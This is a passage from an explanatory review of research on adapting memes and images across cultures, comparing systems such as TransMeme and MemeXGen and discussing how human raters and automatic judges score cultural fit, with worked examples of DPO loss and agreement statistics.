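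Sometimes the Adapter changes the picture as well. In one meme it replaced Loopy, a beaver from a South Korean cartoon, with Pikachu, who is more familiar to the new audience. In another it replaced a red envelope, a traditional Chinese way to give money, with a record of a bank transfer. The transfer shows that somebody has received money but lacks the envelope's association with festivals and family. That loss matters if the joke is about the occasion rather than the money.

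### Training the Rewriter on people's preferences

The Rewriter is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, further trained on how people talk online. Zheng and colleagues collected 500 Chinese and 500 English slang or colloquial expressions, had the model produce several translations of each, and asked people to rank them. They then trained the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes it more likely to produce translations that people prefer and less likely to produce ones they reject.

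For each pair of a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the source text with the instructions for adapting it, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much a change in the probabilities counts.

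The two models start out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected text, the bracket becomes $\log 2 - \log 0.5 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.5$ (a value chosen for the arithmetic), $\sigma$ is two-thirds and the loss falls to about 0.41.

An automatic judge scored captions for 200 memes from the trained Rewriter and two alternatives. The Rewriter averaged 4.18 out of 5 for naturalness, cultural quality and humour, compared with 2.84 for the same model without the extra training and 3.84 for Qwen3-Max, a much larger general model. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, because ranking translations of 1,000 expressions is a modest amount of work. Qwen3-Max was also the judge, so if its scoring was biased towards its own captions, the Rewriter's real lead over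 it may be larger.

### How TransMeme compares with simpler systems

Five bilingual raters scored adaptations of 200 memes, half from Chinese to American culture and half the reverse. They compared TransMeme with three other systems: MemeXGen's pipeline, a system that used Qwen-Image-2.0 to adapt the meme in a single step, and a single-agent system in which one vision-language model planned the whole adaptation before Qwen-Image-2.0 drew it.

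| System | Intent | Cultural adaptation | Text and image | Expression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMeme | 3.95 | 4.10 | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.12 |
| Single agent | 3.39 | 3.14 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 3.10 |
| MemeXGen's pipeline | 1.72 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Single step | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.22 |

TransMeme leads the single agent by about one point. Nearly half of that comes from expression, which covers fluency, naturalness and general presentation, while the lead on preserving intent is 0.57. So the extra agents and training improved how the memes read more than how well they kept the point of the original. MemeXGen's pipeline scored 1.81, less than half of what its own raters gave it.

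The test shows clearly that planning helps, since the single-step system was almost useless. It is weaker evidence that planning needs five agents, because TransMeme differs from the single-agent system in its trained Rewriter and its chance to revise, as well as in its division of work.

Zheng and colleagues therefore also removed only the Adapter's cultural planning. Among the 181 memes for which the system had used planning, an automatic judge preferred the full system's version in 180 cases. The versions made without planning scored about 1.6 on average, compared with almost 4.0 for those made with it. This may somewhat overstate the effect, because the other agents were designed to receive a plan, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

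### Is adapting Chinese memes harder?

Zheng and colleagues used an automatic judge to score the full test of 1,000 memes, 500 in each direction. TransMeme, the single-agent system and the single-step system all scored higher when adapting Chinese memes into English. Only MemeXGen's pipeline scored higher in the other direction. This result matches the text of the MemeXGen paper and contradicts its table, but it is weak evidence for either because the pipeline scored very low in this test.

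TransMeme's internal records seem to point the other way, because Chinese memes gave it more trouble:

| Out of 500 memes in each direction | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Used cultural planning | 155 | 26 |
| Critic asked for revision | 106 | 19 |
| Another system ranked first | 215 | 185 |

The Critic sent back 21.2 percent of adaptations into English and 3.8 percent of those into Chinese. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adapting Chinese memes for American audiences requires more cultural work than the reverse. If so, it is unclear why adaptations into English scored higher on average.

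The higher overall average for adaptations into English must come mostly from the memes that needed no revision. Revision raised the average for the difficult memes adapted into English from 2.40 to 3.63, but revised adaptations into Chinese ended up higher, at 4.16.

The Critic may also miss problems in English memes. All of TransMeme's agents are Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they may be better at noticing when a Chinese reference needs explaining than when an American one does. A reference that the Interpreter doesn't recognise can't prompt the Critic to ask for changes. The revision rate therefore reflects only the problems the system detected.

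The output language could also matter. The single-step system also scored higher in English, even though it does no explicit cultural analysis. The image model may write English captions more neatly than Chinese ones, or the judge may be more lenient towards English.

The score for each direction therefore mixes the difficulty of the original joke with the system's ability in the target language and the strictness of the judge. Mixing in professional translators' versions of the same memes would help separate these factors, much as unlabelled real photographs would in CultDiff. Researchers could also compare only memes whose jokes need no local knowledge, such as one about a cat falling off a table. Any remaining gap would probably come from the language or the judge rather than the culture.

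### Why TransMeme's jokes fall flat

The automatic judge ranked another system above TransMeme for 400 of the 1,000 memes. Zheng and colleagues went through these cases by hand and gave each one a main cause:

| Cause | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak humour | 157 (73.0%) | 114 (61.6%) | 271 (67.8%) |
| Text and image don't match | 50 (23.3%) | 58 (31.4%) | 108 (27.0%) |
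| Missing cultural knowledge | 8 (3.7%) | 13 (7.0%) | 21 (5.3%) |

Most of the adaptations with weak humour were understandable and kept the intended meaning, but were less witty or natural than a competitor's. These figures show which kind of mistake is most common when TransMeme loses. They are not a failure rate, because an adaptation that loses may still be good, and one that wins may not be funny.

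Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is turning cultural references into good jokes, rather than recognising the references. This conclusion applies after cultural planning had already made a large difference to 181 memes and the Critic had sent back 125 adaptations, 75 of which had a cultural mismatch. The 5.3 percent remained after these repairs. Without cultural planning, a system would presumably have many more failures of this kind.

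The Critic's record also helps explain why weak humour is so common among the failures. It requested revision only once for weak humour or awkward wording and only twice for a mismatch between text and image, whereas people later found 271 and 108 such cases, respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because the Critic checked drafts on their own while the judge compared finished memes, but the system can't fix jokes that its Critic accepts. The Rewriter's training probably doesn't fill this gap, because it used human rankings of slang translations, and a caption can translate slang well without being funny.

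Weak humour is also hard to distinguish from missing cultural knowledge. A writer adapting the burger pun from *PunMemeCN* for Americans must find an English phrase as familiar as the Chinese one and know which jokes about overeating or needless meddling are already stale. If the writer gets this wrong because they don't know the audience well enough, the adaptation would look like weak humour.

Researchers could ask TransMeme to write new captions for American memes for American readers, and have people compare them with the originals. If these captions were as flat as the cross-cultural adaptations, the problem would mostly be that the system is bad at humour in general. If they were much funnier than the adaptations, the main difficulty would be crossing cultures, even where the system had recognised every reference.

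## How people rate cultural fit

People judge whether an adapted meme works or a wedding picture looks right, so the results in the last few sections depend on who the raters were and what researchers asked them. Three of the studies made very different choices. Zhao, Zhang and Ignat (2026) tested the meme system MemeXGen in *Beyond Translation*, Zheng and colleagues tested TransMeme, and Nayak and colleagues built the CulturalFrames benchmark for generated pictures.

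| | MemeXGen | TransMeme | CulturalFrames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 bilingual, bicultural people | 5 trained bilingual people | 25 to 83 locally raised people per country |
| Material | 628 adapted memes | 4 versions each of 200 memes | 3,637 pictures |
| Raters per item | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| What raters compare | Original and adaptation | Original and all four versions, unlabelled and in random order | Prompt and one picture |
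| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, plus a ranking | 0, 0.5 or 1; yes or no for stereotypes; 1 to 5 overall |
| Overall score | Average of five ratings | Average of four ratings | Separate question |

The last row matters because, if the overall score is an average, good ratings on some qualities can hide a failure on another. In MemeXGen, a meme with a clear caption and an attractive picture but no trace of the original joke might get 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1, which averages 3.8.

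A separate overall question avoids this because raters decide for themselves what matters most. But the overall question in CulturalFrames asks how well the image reflects the prompt, which nearly repeats the question about matching the prompt. This overlap probably explains part of the 0.68 correlation between the two ratings. Nayak and colleagues conclude that raters care more about faithfulness than about image quality, but the question's wording makes that conclusion less secure.

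Raters saw only one picture per prompt from each model, which could also be a problem because a model might do better on a second attempt. Nayak and colleagues checked this by generating four pictures per prompt with FLUX.1-dev. On a standard measure of variety, the four were equivalent to only 1.5 different pictures on average. The researchers also inspected four pictures for each of 20 prompts that raters had already criticised, and for every prompt at least three of the four had the same fault. One picture is therefore usually enough to reveal a mistake, such as visitors wearing shoes into a Hindu temple.

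### Three definitions of cultural fit

In MemeXGen, cultural fit covers the target culture's style of humour, suitable references, how relatable the meme is, and whether it avoids misunderstandings. Raters have to combine these into one number. If a meme has the right references but the wrong kind of humour, two raters who agree on both points might still give it a 2 and a 4 because they weigh the two differently.

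TransMeme's raters score cultural adaptation by how understandable, natural and appropriate the result is for its new audience. A separate rating for expression also covers naturalness, so an awkward caption can lose points twice.

The closest thing CulturalFrames has to a cultural fit rating is its score for how well a picture matches the prompt, which covers both explicit and implicit expectations. The instructions give the example of people offering flowers to a statue of Saraswati, a Hindu goddess. The people, the flowers and the statue are explicit, while suitable clothes and the statue's traditional features, such as a stringed instrument called a veena, are implicit. Raters also judge separately whether the picture shows a narrow, over-generalised or inaccurate view of their culture.

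Raters using these definitions can judge the same change differently. When TransMeme replaced the Korean cartoon beaver Loopy with Pikachu, the meme became easier for its new audience to understand, which counts in its favor under cultural adaptation. But Pikachu is Japanese, so the change added nothing specific to either Chinese or American culture. A rater looking for implicit cultural details would have no reason to give it credit.

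Raters need a separate question about stereotypes because stereotypes barely affect the other scores. In CulturalFrames, the correlation between a stereotype flag and the overall score was only −0.21. Zhao and colleagues did check for offence, and human raters judged 92.8 percent of MemeXGen's output inoffensive. But a stereotype can be inoffensive, and a familiar one might even make a meme seem more relatable.

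### What different raters can judge

Raters must understand both the original meme and the new one to judge whether the new one keeps the joke. MemeXGen's three raters were well qualified for this: a native Chinese speaker with a doctorate in communication studies and more than ten years in the United States, an American-born Chinese speaker with a master's degree in comparative cultural studies, and a professional translator who had adapted memes before.

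Bilingual raters who have seen the original meme find it harder to judge how the new version would seem to its actual audience. A rater who has just read a Chinese meme about *neijuan*, or pointless competition, can tell what "The grind never stops" is meant to convey, but an American who sees only the new version may think it is a boast. TransMeme's raters have the same difficulty, since they also saw the originals. Researchers could solve this by using two groups, with bilingual raters judging whether the new version keeps the original's intent, and people who know only the target culture saying what they think the meme means and whether it is funny.

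The raters in CulturalFrames are much closer to an ordinary local audience. They can notice when a scene lacks something they grew up with, but only three of them judged each picture. They were also not representative of their countries. They came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 78 percent of the Chilean group were men.

Age may have affected the comparison between countries. Raters aged 45 or over gave an average score of 0.68 for how well pictures matched the prompt, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24. Randomly chosen groups differed by only about 0.01. The Japanese raters had an average age of 44, while the averages elsewhere were between 31 and 38, so some of Japan's low scores may reflect older raters rather than worse pictures. Age can't fully explain those scores, because even the youngest Japanese group averaged only 0.69. The age gaps within single countries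 are less reliable. In Chile, the oldest group averaged 0.45 and the youngest 0.77, but there were only 35 Chilean raters, so a few strict ones could have produced that gap.

Raters from outside a region can mistake stereotyped pictures for representative ones. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected more than 65,000 judgments from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia on real and generated pictures of six common things, including cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. One person in each region judged each item. Outsiders more often accepted stereotypes as representative, such as rural scenes with basic infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia. People from the region more often accepted pictures with few distinctive features, such as a plain bag or an ordinary street.

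A panel of outsiders might prefer a model that shows cultures as more uniform than they are. Hall and colleagues still recommend using both insiders and outsiders, because a picture that outsiders accept and insiders reject is probably a stereotype. Coming from the same continent is also a weak qualification for judging a picture, since some raters said that real photographs of cooking pots from their own region didn't show a cooking pot.

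### Correlation and absolute agreement

Suppose one rater gives three memes 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. Their scores have a correlation of 1, but they never give the same meme the same score. If 4 is the pass mark, the first rater passes two memes and the second passes one.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can take this difference into account. The version called ICC(2,1) estimates how far a single rating depends on the item rather than on who rated it:

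$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is the variance between items, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is whatever remains. In the example, the memes' average scores are 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 1. The raters' averages are 4 and 3, which have a variance of 0.5. Nothing is left over, so

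$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0} \approx 0.67$$

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if ratings had nothing to do with the items, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. The two raters are always one point apart, so $D_o = 1$. Pairs drawn at random from all six scores have an average squared difference of 2.2, so alpha is $1 - 1/2.2 \approx 0.55$. The same six ratings give 1.00, 0.67 or 0.55, depending on the statistic.

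Agreement also depends on how varied the items are. If the first rater gives 5, 3 and 2 and the second gives 4, 2 and 1, they are still one point apart on every meme, but the variance between memes rises to 2.33 and the ICC rises to 0.82. A study can therefore report higher agreement just because it included some very bad items.

### How much the raters agreed

In CulturalFrames, alpha was 0.32 for matching the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. An alpha of 0.32 means that raters looking at the same picture disagreed 68 percent as much as randomly paired ratings would. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to aim for 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions below that, but low agreement is normal for this subject. By country, alpha for matching the prompt ranged from 0.24 to 0.42, compared with 0.09 to 0.58 in CUBE, the earlier benchmark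 of cultural objects.

Averaging several ratings helps. If the reliability of one rating is $r$, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Using alpha as a rough value for $r$, three raters give a reliability of $0.96/1.64 \approx 0.59$. Reaching 0.8 would take nine raters per picture. The score for any single picture in CulturalFrames is therefore quite uncertain. Each model's average is much more reliable because it covers hundreds of pictures, so most of the random differences cancel out. Averaging doesn't fix comparisons between countries, because one country's raters may be stricter as a group than another's.

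TransMeme's agreement looks far higher, with an ICC between 0.77 for cultural adaptation and 0.84 for intent. Training probably helped, since all five raters studied a guideline that covered common difficult cases. But much of the difference could come from the range of quality in the test. The four systems' averages for intent ran from 1.19 to 3.95, and their variance is about 1.30. Imagine raters who can tell only which system made a meme, and whose scores otherwise vary at random by about half a point, which is a variance of 0.25. Their ICC would be

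$$\frac{1.30}{1.30 + 0.25} \approx 0.84$$

These imaginary raters would match the published figure even though they agreed on no differences between memes from the same system. The real raters probably agreed on some of those differences, but 0.84 is mainly evidence that people can tell a good system from a very bad one.

TransMeme's raters also ranked the four versions of each meme, which is a harder test of agreement. Their agreement on the full ranking was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.604 on a scale from 0 to 1. With five raters, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of raters' rankings. Agreement on the best version was also moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.554, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

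For MemeXGen, Zhao and colleagues published only the correlations between each pair of raters, which were 0.58, 0.72 and 0.81, and described them as moderate to strong agreement. But the three raters' average scores were 4.42, 4.09 and 3.31, so a 4 was below average for the first rater and above average for the third. The first rater cared mainly about whether a meme was entertaining, while the third was strict about cultural authenticity and precise language.

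The ICC would take this gap into account, but calculating it requires the standard deviation of each rater's scores. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.8 for all three, the ICC would be about 0.47, even though the average correlation is 0.70. All three raters scored every meme, so their strictness doesn't distort comparisons between memes, but it does affect the average score. MemeXGen would have averaged about 4.4 with three raters like the first and about 3.3 with three like the last.

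### Why the same pipeline scored 3.9 and 1.8

Zheng and colleagues used MemeXGen's pipeline as a baseline in their own test, which makes it possible to compare two sets of ratings for roughly the same system. These are the averages over both directions of adaptation:

| Rating | In MemeXGen's study | In TransMeme's study |
|---|---|---|
| Intent preservation | 3.67 | 1.72 |
| Cultural fit or adaptation | 3.84 | 1.82 |
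| Text and image together | 4.06 | 1.91 |
| Average of all ratings | 3.94 | 1.81 |

A gap of more than two points is hard to explain by differences in how strict the raters were. MemeXGen's strictest rater gave an average of 3.31, and TransMeme's raters would have to be a point and a half stricter than that to account for the gap.

Side-by-side comparison probably explains some of the difference in ratings. MemeXGen's raters compared each adaptation only with the original. TransMeme's raters also saw three other versions, and a vague caption looks worse next to a good one. But the better versions didn't push all the others to the bottom of the scale, since the single-agent system still averaged 3.10.

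The memes themselves may also have differed. MemeXGen's pipeline ends with a manual check that the text is readable, the words fit the picture and the caption doesn't cover anything important. If people fixed or removed bad results during this check, the published scores partly reflect human editing. Zheng and colleagues may have run the pipeline without the check, or with different settings. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own system.

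The evidence doesn't show how much each of these reasons contributed, but an experiment could. MemeXGen's adaptations are public, so TransMeme's raters could score a sample of them one at a time and then again next to other systems' versions. The difference between the two rounds would be the effect of comparison. If the first-round scores were close to 3.9, the raters would not be the problem. If they were still near 1.8, the likely cause would be the raters or the instructions, rather than the way Zheng and colleagues ran the pipeline.

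Until then, scores of 3.9 in one study and 4.1 in another don't show which system is better. Comparisons within a study are much more reliable, and TransMeme scored statistically significantly higher than all three baselines on every rating.

Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Raters in CulturalFrames flagged 10 to 16 percent of pictures as stereotypical, while participants in a study by Kiden and colleagues flagged nearly 75 percent. The two studies used different models and prompts. Participants in the second study also wrote down their expectations beforehand and saw at least three pictures for each prompt, which makes repetition easier to notice.

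### Community-led and thick evaluation

Kiden and colleagues originally planned a benchmark based on a long list of cultural elements. They dropped this plan after workshop participants, especially experts in cultural studies, warned against a universal test. Some participants felt that pictures were "kind of off" but couldn't say why, a reaction that a checklist can't record.

The researchers instead developed a six-step method. Evaluators describe their background, agree on prompts, and write down what they expect to see. They then generate at least three pictures per prompt, score them, and discuss the results with others from the same culture. The scores cover how realistic and coherent a picture is, whether it is stereotypical or demeaning, and how it makes the evaluator feel. Team members and 16 outside evaluators tried the method on 312 pictures from Google's Gemini for eight countries.

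Discussion revealed objections that were not apparent from the scores. Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional scores to pictures of Irish families, partly because the constant pints of Guinness made them laugh. But in discussion they described an accumulation of small insults, and one said that everybody must think the Irish do nothing but drink.

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that most evaluations of AI pictures are "thin" because they check objects rather than social meaning. They borrow the terms "thin" and "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that one eye closed, while a thick description includes what the wink meant, such as a signal, a flirtation or a joke.

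They worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore, and commented on the resulting pictures alone. They then met for workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined so that participants could decide what the words meant. Five kinds of judgment emerged:

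- **Incorrectness:** the picture gets a real thing wrong, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness:** common sights never appear. One participant noticed that pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches.
- **Specificity:** the details belong to another group or region, such as a sari that isn't in the Marathi style.
- **Coherence:** the elements don't belong together. In one picture, people were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, which a participant said is never done.
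- **Connotation:** the details are possible but convey an unwelcome message, as when every Pakistani man has a beard.

Only the first of these has a clear right answer that an outsider could look up. The gurdwara picture could show accurate buildings, boats and clothes and still look absurd to anyone who has visited a gurdwara. An earlier study, *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), also found that South Asian participants didn't expect absolute accuracy for subjects with many possible versions, such as a family.

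Thick evaluation is convincing as an account of how people judge pictures. It is less clear that it would change which model ranks highest, because Qadri and colleagues did not compare their participants' discussions with ordinary ratings of the same pictures. Some of the benefit may also come from choosing raters who know the culture. A Sikh rater in CulturalFrames could report the boats as an implicit error without a workshop.

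### The cost of thick evaluation

Thick evaluation takes a lot of time. The South Asian workshops took about 150 hours of participants' time for three countries, not counting transcription, translation or analysis. A developer who wants to compare 20 versions of a model can't repeat that work for each one. Results can also go out of date quickly, because both cultures and models change.

Comparing groups is harder still, because if each group writes its own prompts and decides what counts as good, a difference between two groups might come from the pictures, the prompts or the standards. Kiden and colleagues used the same prompts for every country, which helps, but they had only two or three outside evaluators in each. Ugandan evaluators found 60 percent of the pictures of their country demeaning, while Nigerian evaluators found only 3 percent of theirs demeaning. With so few evaluators,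 this gap is weak evidence that Gemini portrays Nigeria better than Uganda.

Qadri and colleagues, who support thick evaluation, acknowledge that it limits scale and generality, which they say partly reflects real differences between social worlds. They want to combine thick and thin methods. Nayak and colleagues also value depth but chose a larger, quantitative design to compare countries and models. The written explanation that accompanies each low score in their study is a compromise between depth and scale.

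A practical approach could be to run workshops first to find out what people in a culture care about, then turn the results into questions for a larger group. A question like "Would people do this here?" is easy to ask about thousands of pictures, but the pictures' connotations would probably still need discussion.

### Disagreement as error or information

Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as noise and remove it by averaging or majority vote. Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes because they hide how strongly people disagreed and why. Whether removing the disagreement loses anything important depends on its cause.

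Some disagreement between raters is noise. In CulturalFrames, for example, two Polish raters made the same complaint about a picture of pierogi, but one scored it 0 and the other 0.5. Clearer instructions or practice examples could fix this, and averaging the scores does little harm.

In other cases, raters notice different faults. For a picture of a traditional ceremony in KwaZulu-Natal, one South African rater objected that the men weren't wearing animal hide, while another said neither the clothes nor the scenery looked like the province's. Researchers should combine these comments rather than choose between them.

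Sometimes one rater knows something that the others don't. Kiden and colleagues' Swiss group judged a picture of a person in Switzerland wearing Bavarian lederhosen. The two French-speaking evaluators gave it 5 and 4 for coherence, and the only German speaker gave it 1. The German speaker was right, but the average is 3.3 and a majority vote would pass the picture. A workshop can help with such disagreements because participants learn from each other. In Pakistan, a participant from Skardu described egg-breaking contests at the spring festival of Nauroz, while another had never heard of Nauroz being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi.

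High agreement among raters can mean that they are too alike. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, average alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from −0.06 for Nigeria to 0.53 for Pakistan. The groups for Pakistan and Ireland, which had the highest agreement, consisted of women of similar ages. A researcher could raise alpha by recruiting similar people, but would miss what others would have noticed. Nayak and colleagues make a similar point about the low agreement in their own study, though varied raters are only one possible reason for it.

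Asking the same people to score some of the pictures again a few weeks later would help separate these causes. If each person's scores changed as much as scores differ between people, most of the disagreement would be noise. If each person's scores stayed consistent, the differences between people would reflect stable habits, knowledge or values, and the written reasons could help show which.

More knowledge would not settle a disagreement about values. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant thought the pictures should represent the culture by showing women in traditional clothes, rather than showing a small minority of women. Another objected that every picture showed the same thing, and suggested that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society". The two could agree about what women in Pakistan wear and still disagree about what the pictures should show. The second participant's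 suggestion is also about the whole set of pictures, so a rater could not express it by scoring a single picture.

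## Whether automatic judges can replace human raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive. *Towards Automatic Evaluation for Image Transcreation* (Khanuja, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that rating about 3,500 adapted pictures cost roughly $4,000, with only one rater per picture. The judge that Chang and Chen built to check implicit expectations could score the same number of pictures in about 12 minutes on a single graphics card. But automatic scores are only useful if they match people's ratings closely enough, and people from different cultures don't always give the same ratings.

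### Four ways to score a picture

CLIPScore compares the embeddings of a picture and its prompt, so it misses details that the prompt leaves out, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. It can also give a less faithful picture a higher score, as in *Culture in Action*, where a picture with elephants outscored a more faithful picture of the Indonesian game "elephant ant man". CLIPScore can favour the wrong model too. *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested stories that models wrote about pictures. The small model SmolVLM2 did very well on CLIPScore, but people gave its stories 3.42 out of 10 for cultural authenticity, compared with 6.28 for those by Gemma3 12B.

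Question-answering judges score a picture by asking a vision-language model about it. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions, the vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. If a wedding prompt produced three questions, which might be about the bride, the groom and the vows, a picture without the ceremonial fire could still get all three right. VQAScore asks only whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and uses the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score.

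Some automatic judges are reward models trained on people's ratings of pictures or choices between them. HPSv2, for example, is a version of CLIP trained further on such choices. These models reflect the tastes of the people who gave the ratings or made the choices. Nayak and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 did poorly on their benchmark because its training data covered too narrow a range of people and prompts.

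Finally, researchers can ask a vision-language model to score an image and explain the score, as VIEScore does with GPT-4o. GPT-4o has presumably learned about Hindu weddings from text, so it could detect that the fire is missing from an image of one, but it would have to apply that knowledge without being asked about fires.

### Agreement with raters in CulturalFrames

Nayak and colleagues compared judges of all four types with the raters in CulturalFrames. These are the Spearman correlations for the two best judges, along with the model that one of them is based on:

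| | Match with prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward (preference-trained) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o with reasons) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Between human raters | 0.38 | 0.42 |

It is tempting to conclude from the first column that the best judges are almost as good as another person. That would be right if the 0.31 is a correlation with individual raters. If it is a correlation with the average of three raters, the fair comparison is with how well a fourth person would match that average. For a correlation of $r$ between raters and an average of $k$ ratings, this is about

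$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}} = \frac{0.38\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1+2\times 0.38}} \approx 0.50$$

An automatic judge that captured everything the raters' scores have in common would reach a correlation of about 0.80. Disagreement among raters therefore limits how high a judge can score, but it doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.31.

VIEScore's reasons also often differed from people's. Four language models rated how well its explanations matched the raters' complaints, giving an average of 2.19 out of 5. Nayak and colleagues then gave VIEScore the guidelines they had written for human raters, which mention implicit expectations. This improved the results only slightly. The average match between explanations rose to 2.37, and the correlation with people's scores rose from 0.30 to 0.32.

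Training a model to judge images helped more. UnifiedReward's correlations with human ratings were far higher than its base model's, even though its training data wasn't specifically about culture. Part of the weakness of general models may therefore be a lack of training in scoring images, rather than a lack of cultural knowledge.

### Looking up what the picture shows

Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025), in *CAIRE*, try to supply the missing knowledge by looking it up. Their judge works in three steps:

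1. It computes the picture's embedding and finds the 20 most similar entries in BabelNet, a knowledge base with 6 million entries.
2. It picks the entry whose name best matches the picture.
3. It passes the Wikipedia article for that entry, usually along with the picture, to a model that rates from 1 to 5 how relevant the picture is to each culture on a list.

The user supplies the list, which can include cities, religions or ethnic groups. CAIRE therefore doesn't have to treat countries as cultures.

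CAIRE's lookup works well for rare items. On pictures of 68 of them, such as the painted tiles called azulejos, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score from 41.0 to 65.5 out of 100. A text-only model given just the article scored slightly higher, at 68.9, so the judge's accuracy depends mostly on finding the right article. The test may overstate CAIRE's accuracy, because GPT-4o drew up the correct answers and the researchers checked them against Wikipedia, which CAIRE also uses.

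Yayavaram and colleagues asked 20 people in each of ten countries how relevant pictures of everyday subjects, such as breakfasts and weddings, were to their own culture. CAIRE's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with people's average ratings for photographs and 0.56 for generated pictures. The same vision-language model without the lookup reached 0.61 and 0.52, so the lookup adds little when the subject is common. For generated pictures, the correlation ranged from 0.46 in Mexico to 0.68 in India.

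These correlations are much higher than those in CulturalFrames, but the task is easier. An average of 20 ratings contains less noise than an average of three. Only about a tenth of the pictures were meant to show each country, so a judge can do well by telling pictures of India, for example, from all the others, without identifying which pictures of India are accurate.

An image can also be highly relevant to a culture but inaccurate. A picture of a Hindu wedding without a fire is still highly relevant to India, and a picture full of clichés might get the top score. If a model draws the Ghanaian dumpling banku badly, CAIRE may look up whatever real food the picture most resembles. CAIRE is better suited to finding out which culture a model shows by default, such as when a user asks for a "standard breakfast".

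### Comparing a picture with a list of expected features

The scoring method in *Culture in Action* does try to measure accuracy, by comparing the features in a picture with a list of expected ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each propose expected features for the background, clothes, objects, actions and arrangement of people. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors, and a text-embedding model looks for matches with what the picture shows. There are three measures:

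- **Alignment** is the share of expected features that have a match in the picture.
- **Hallucination** is the share of features in the picture that have no match on the expected list.
- **Exaggeration** compares the picture with real photographs. For each stereotype on a separate list, the method measures how much more strongly the generated picture matches it than the photographs do on average, and takes the largest excess.

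The overall score is

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{A + (1-H) + (1-E)}{3}$$

Suppose a picture of a Chinese celebration shows four of ten expected features, so $A = 0.4$. Half of what it shows is not on the list of expected features, so $H = 0.5$. The picture matches the "red lanterns" stereotype at 0.30, compared with 0.22 for real photographs, and no other stereotype has a larger excess, so $E = 0.08$. The score is then about 0.61.

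The hallucination measure overstates errors because it counts features that the language models didn't list. An unlisted feature could be a mistake, a harmless detail such as a window, or a correct variant that the language models left out. The six image models in the study scored from 0.46 to 0.63, but it's unlikely that half of what people see in these pictures is wrong.

Exaggeration, by contrast, hardly affects the overall score. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 across these models, and a difference that large changes the score by less than 0.03. The exaggeration values may also be too low, because the researchers used CLIPScore to choose the real photographs. CLIPScore tends to favour stereotypes, so the photographs may be more stereotyped than ordinary life.

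Even so, the method made weaker models much better judges. People from 11 countries rated how well pictures showed an activity in their country, and these are the Spearman correlations with their ratings:

| Judge | Asked directly | With feature lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| InternVL3 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | not reported |
| Another person | 0.58 | |

The abstract reports a 27 percent improvement, but the correlation rose by 0.27, from 0.20 to 0.47, so it more than doubled. Alignment alone accounted for most of the increase, with a correlation of 0.41 for InternVL3.

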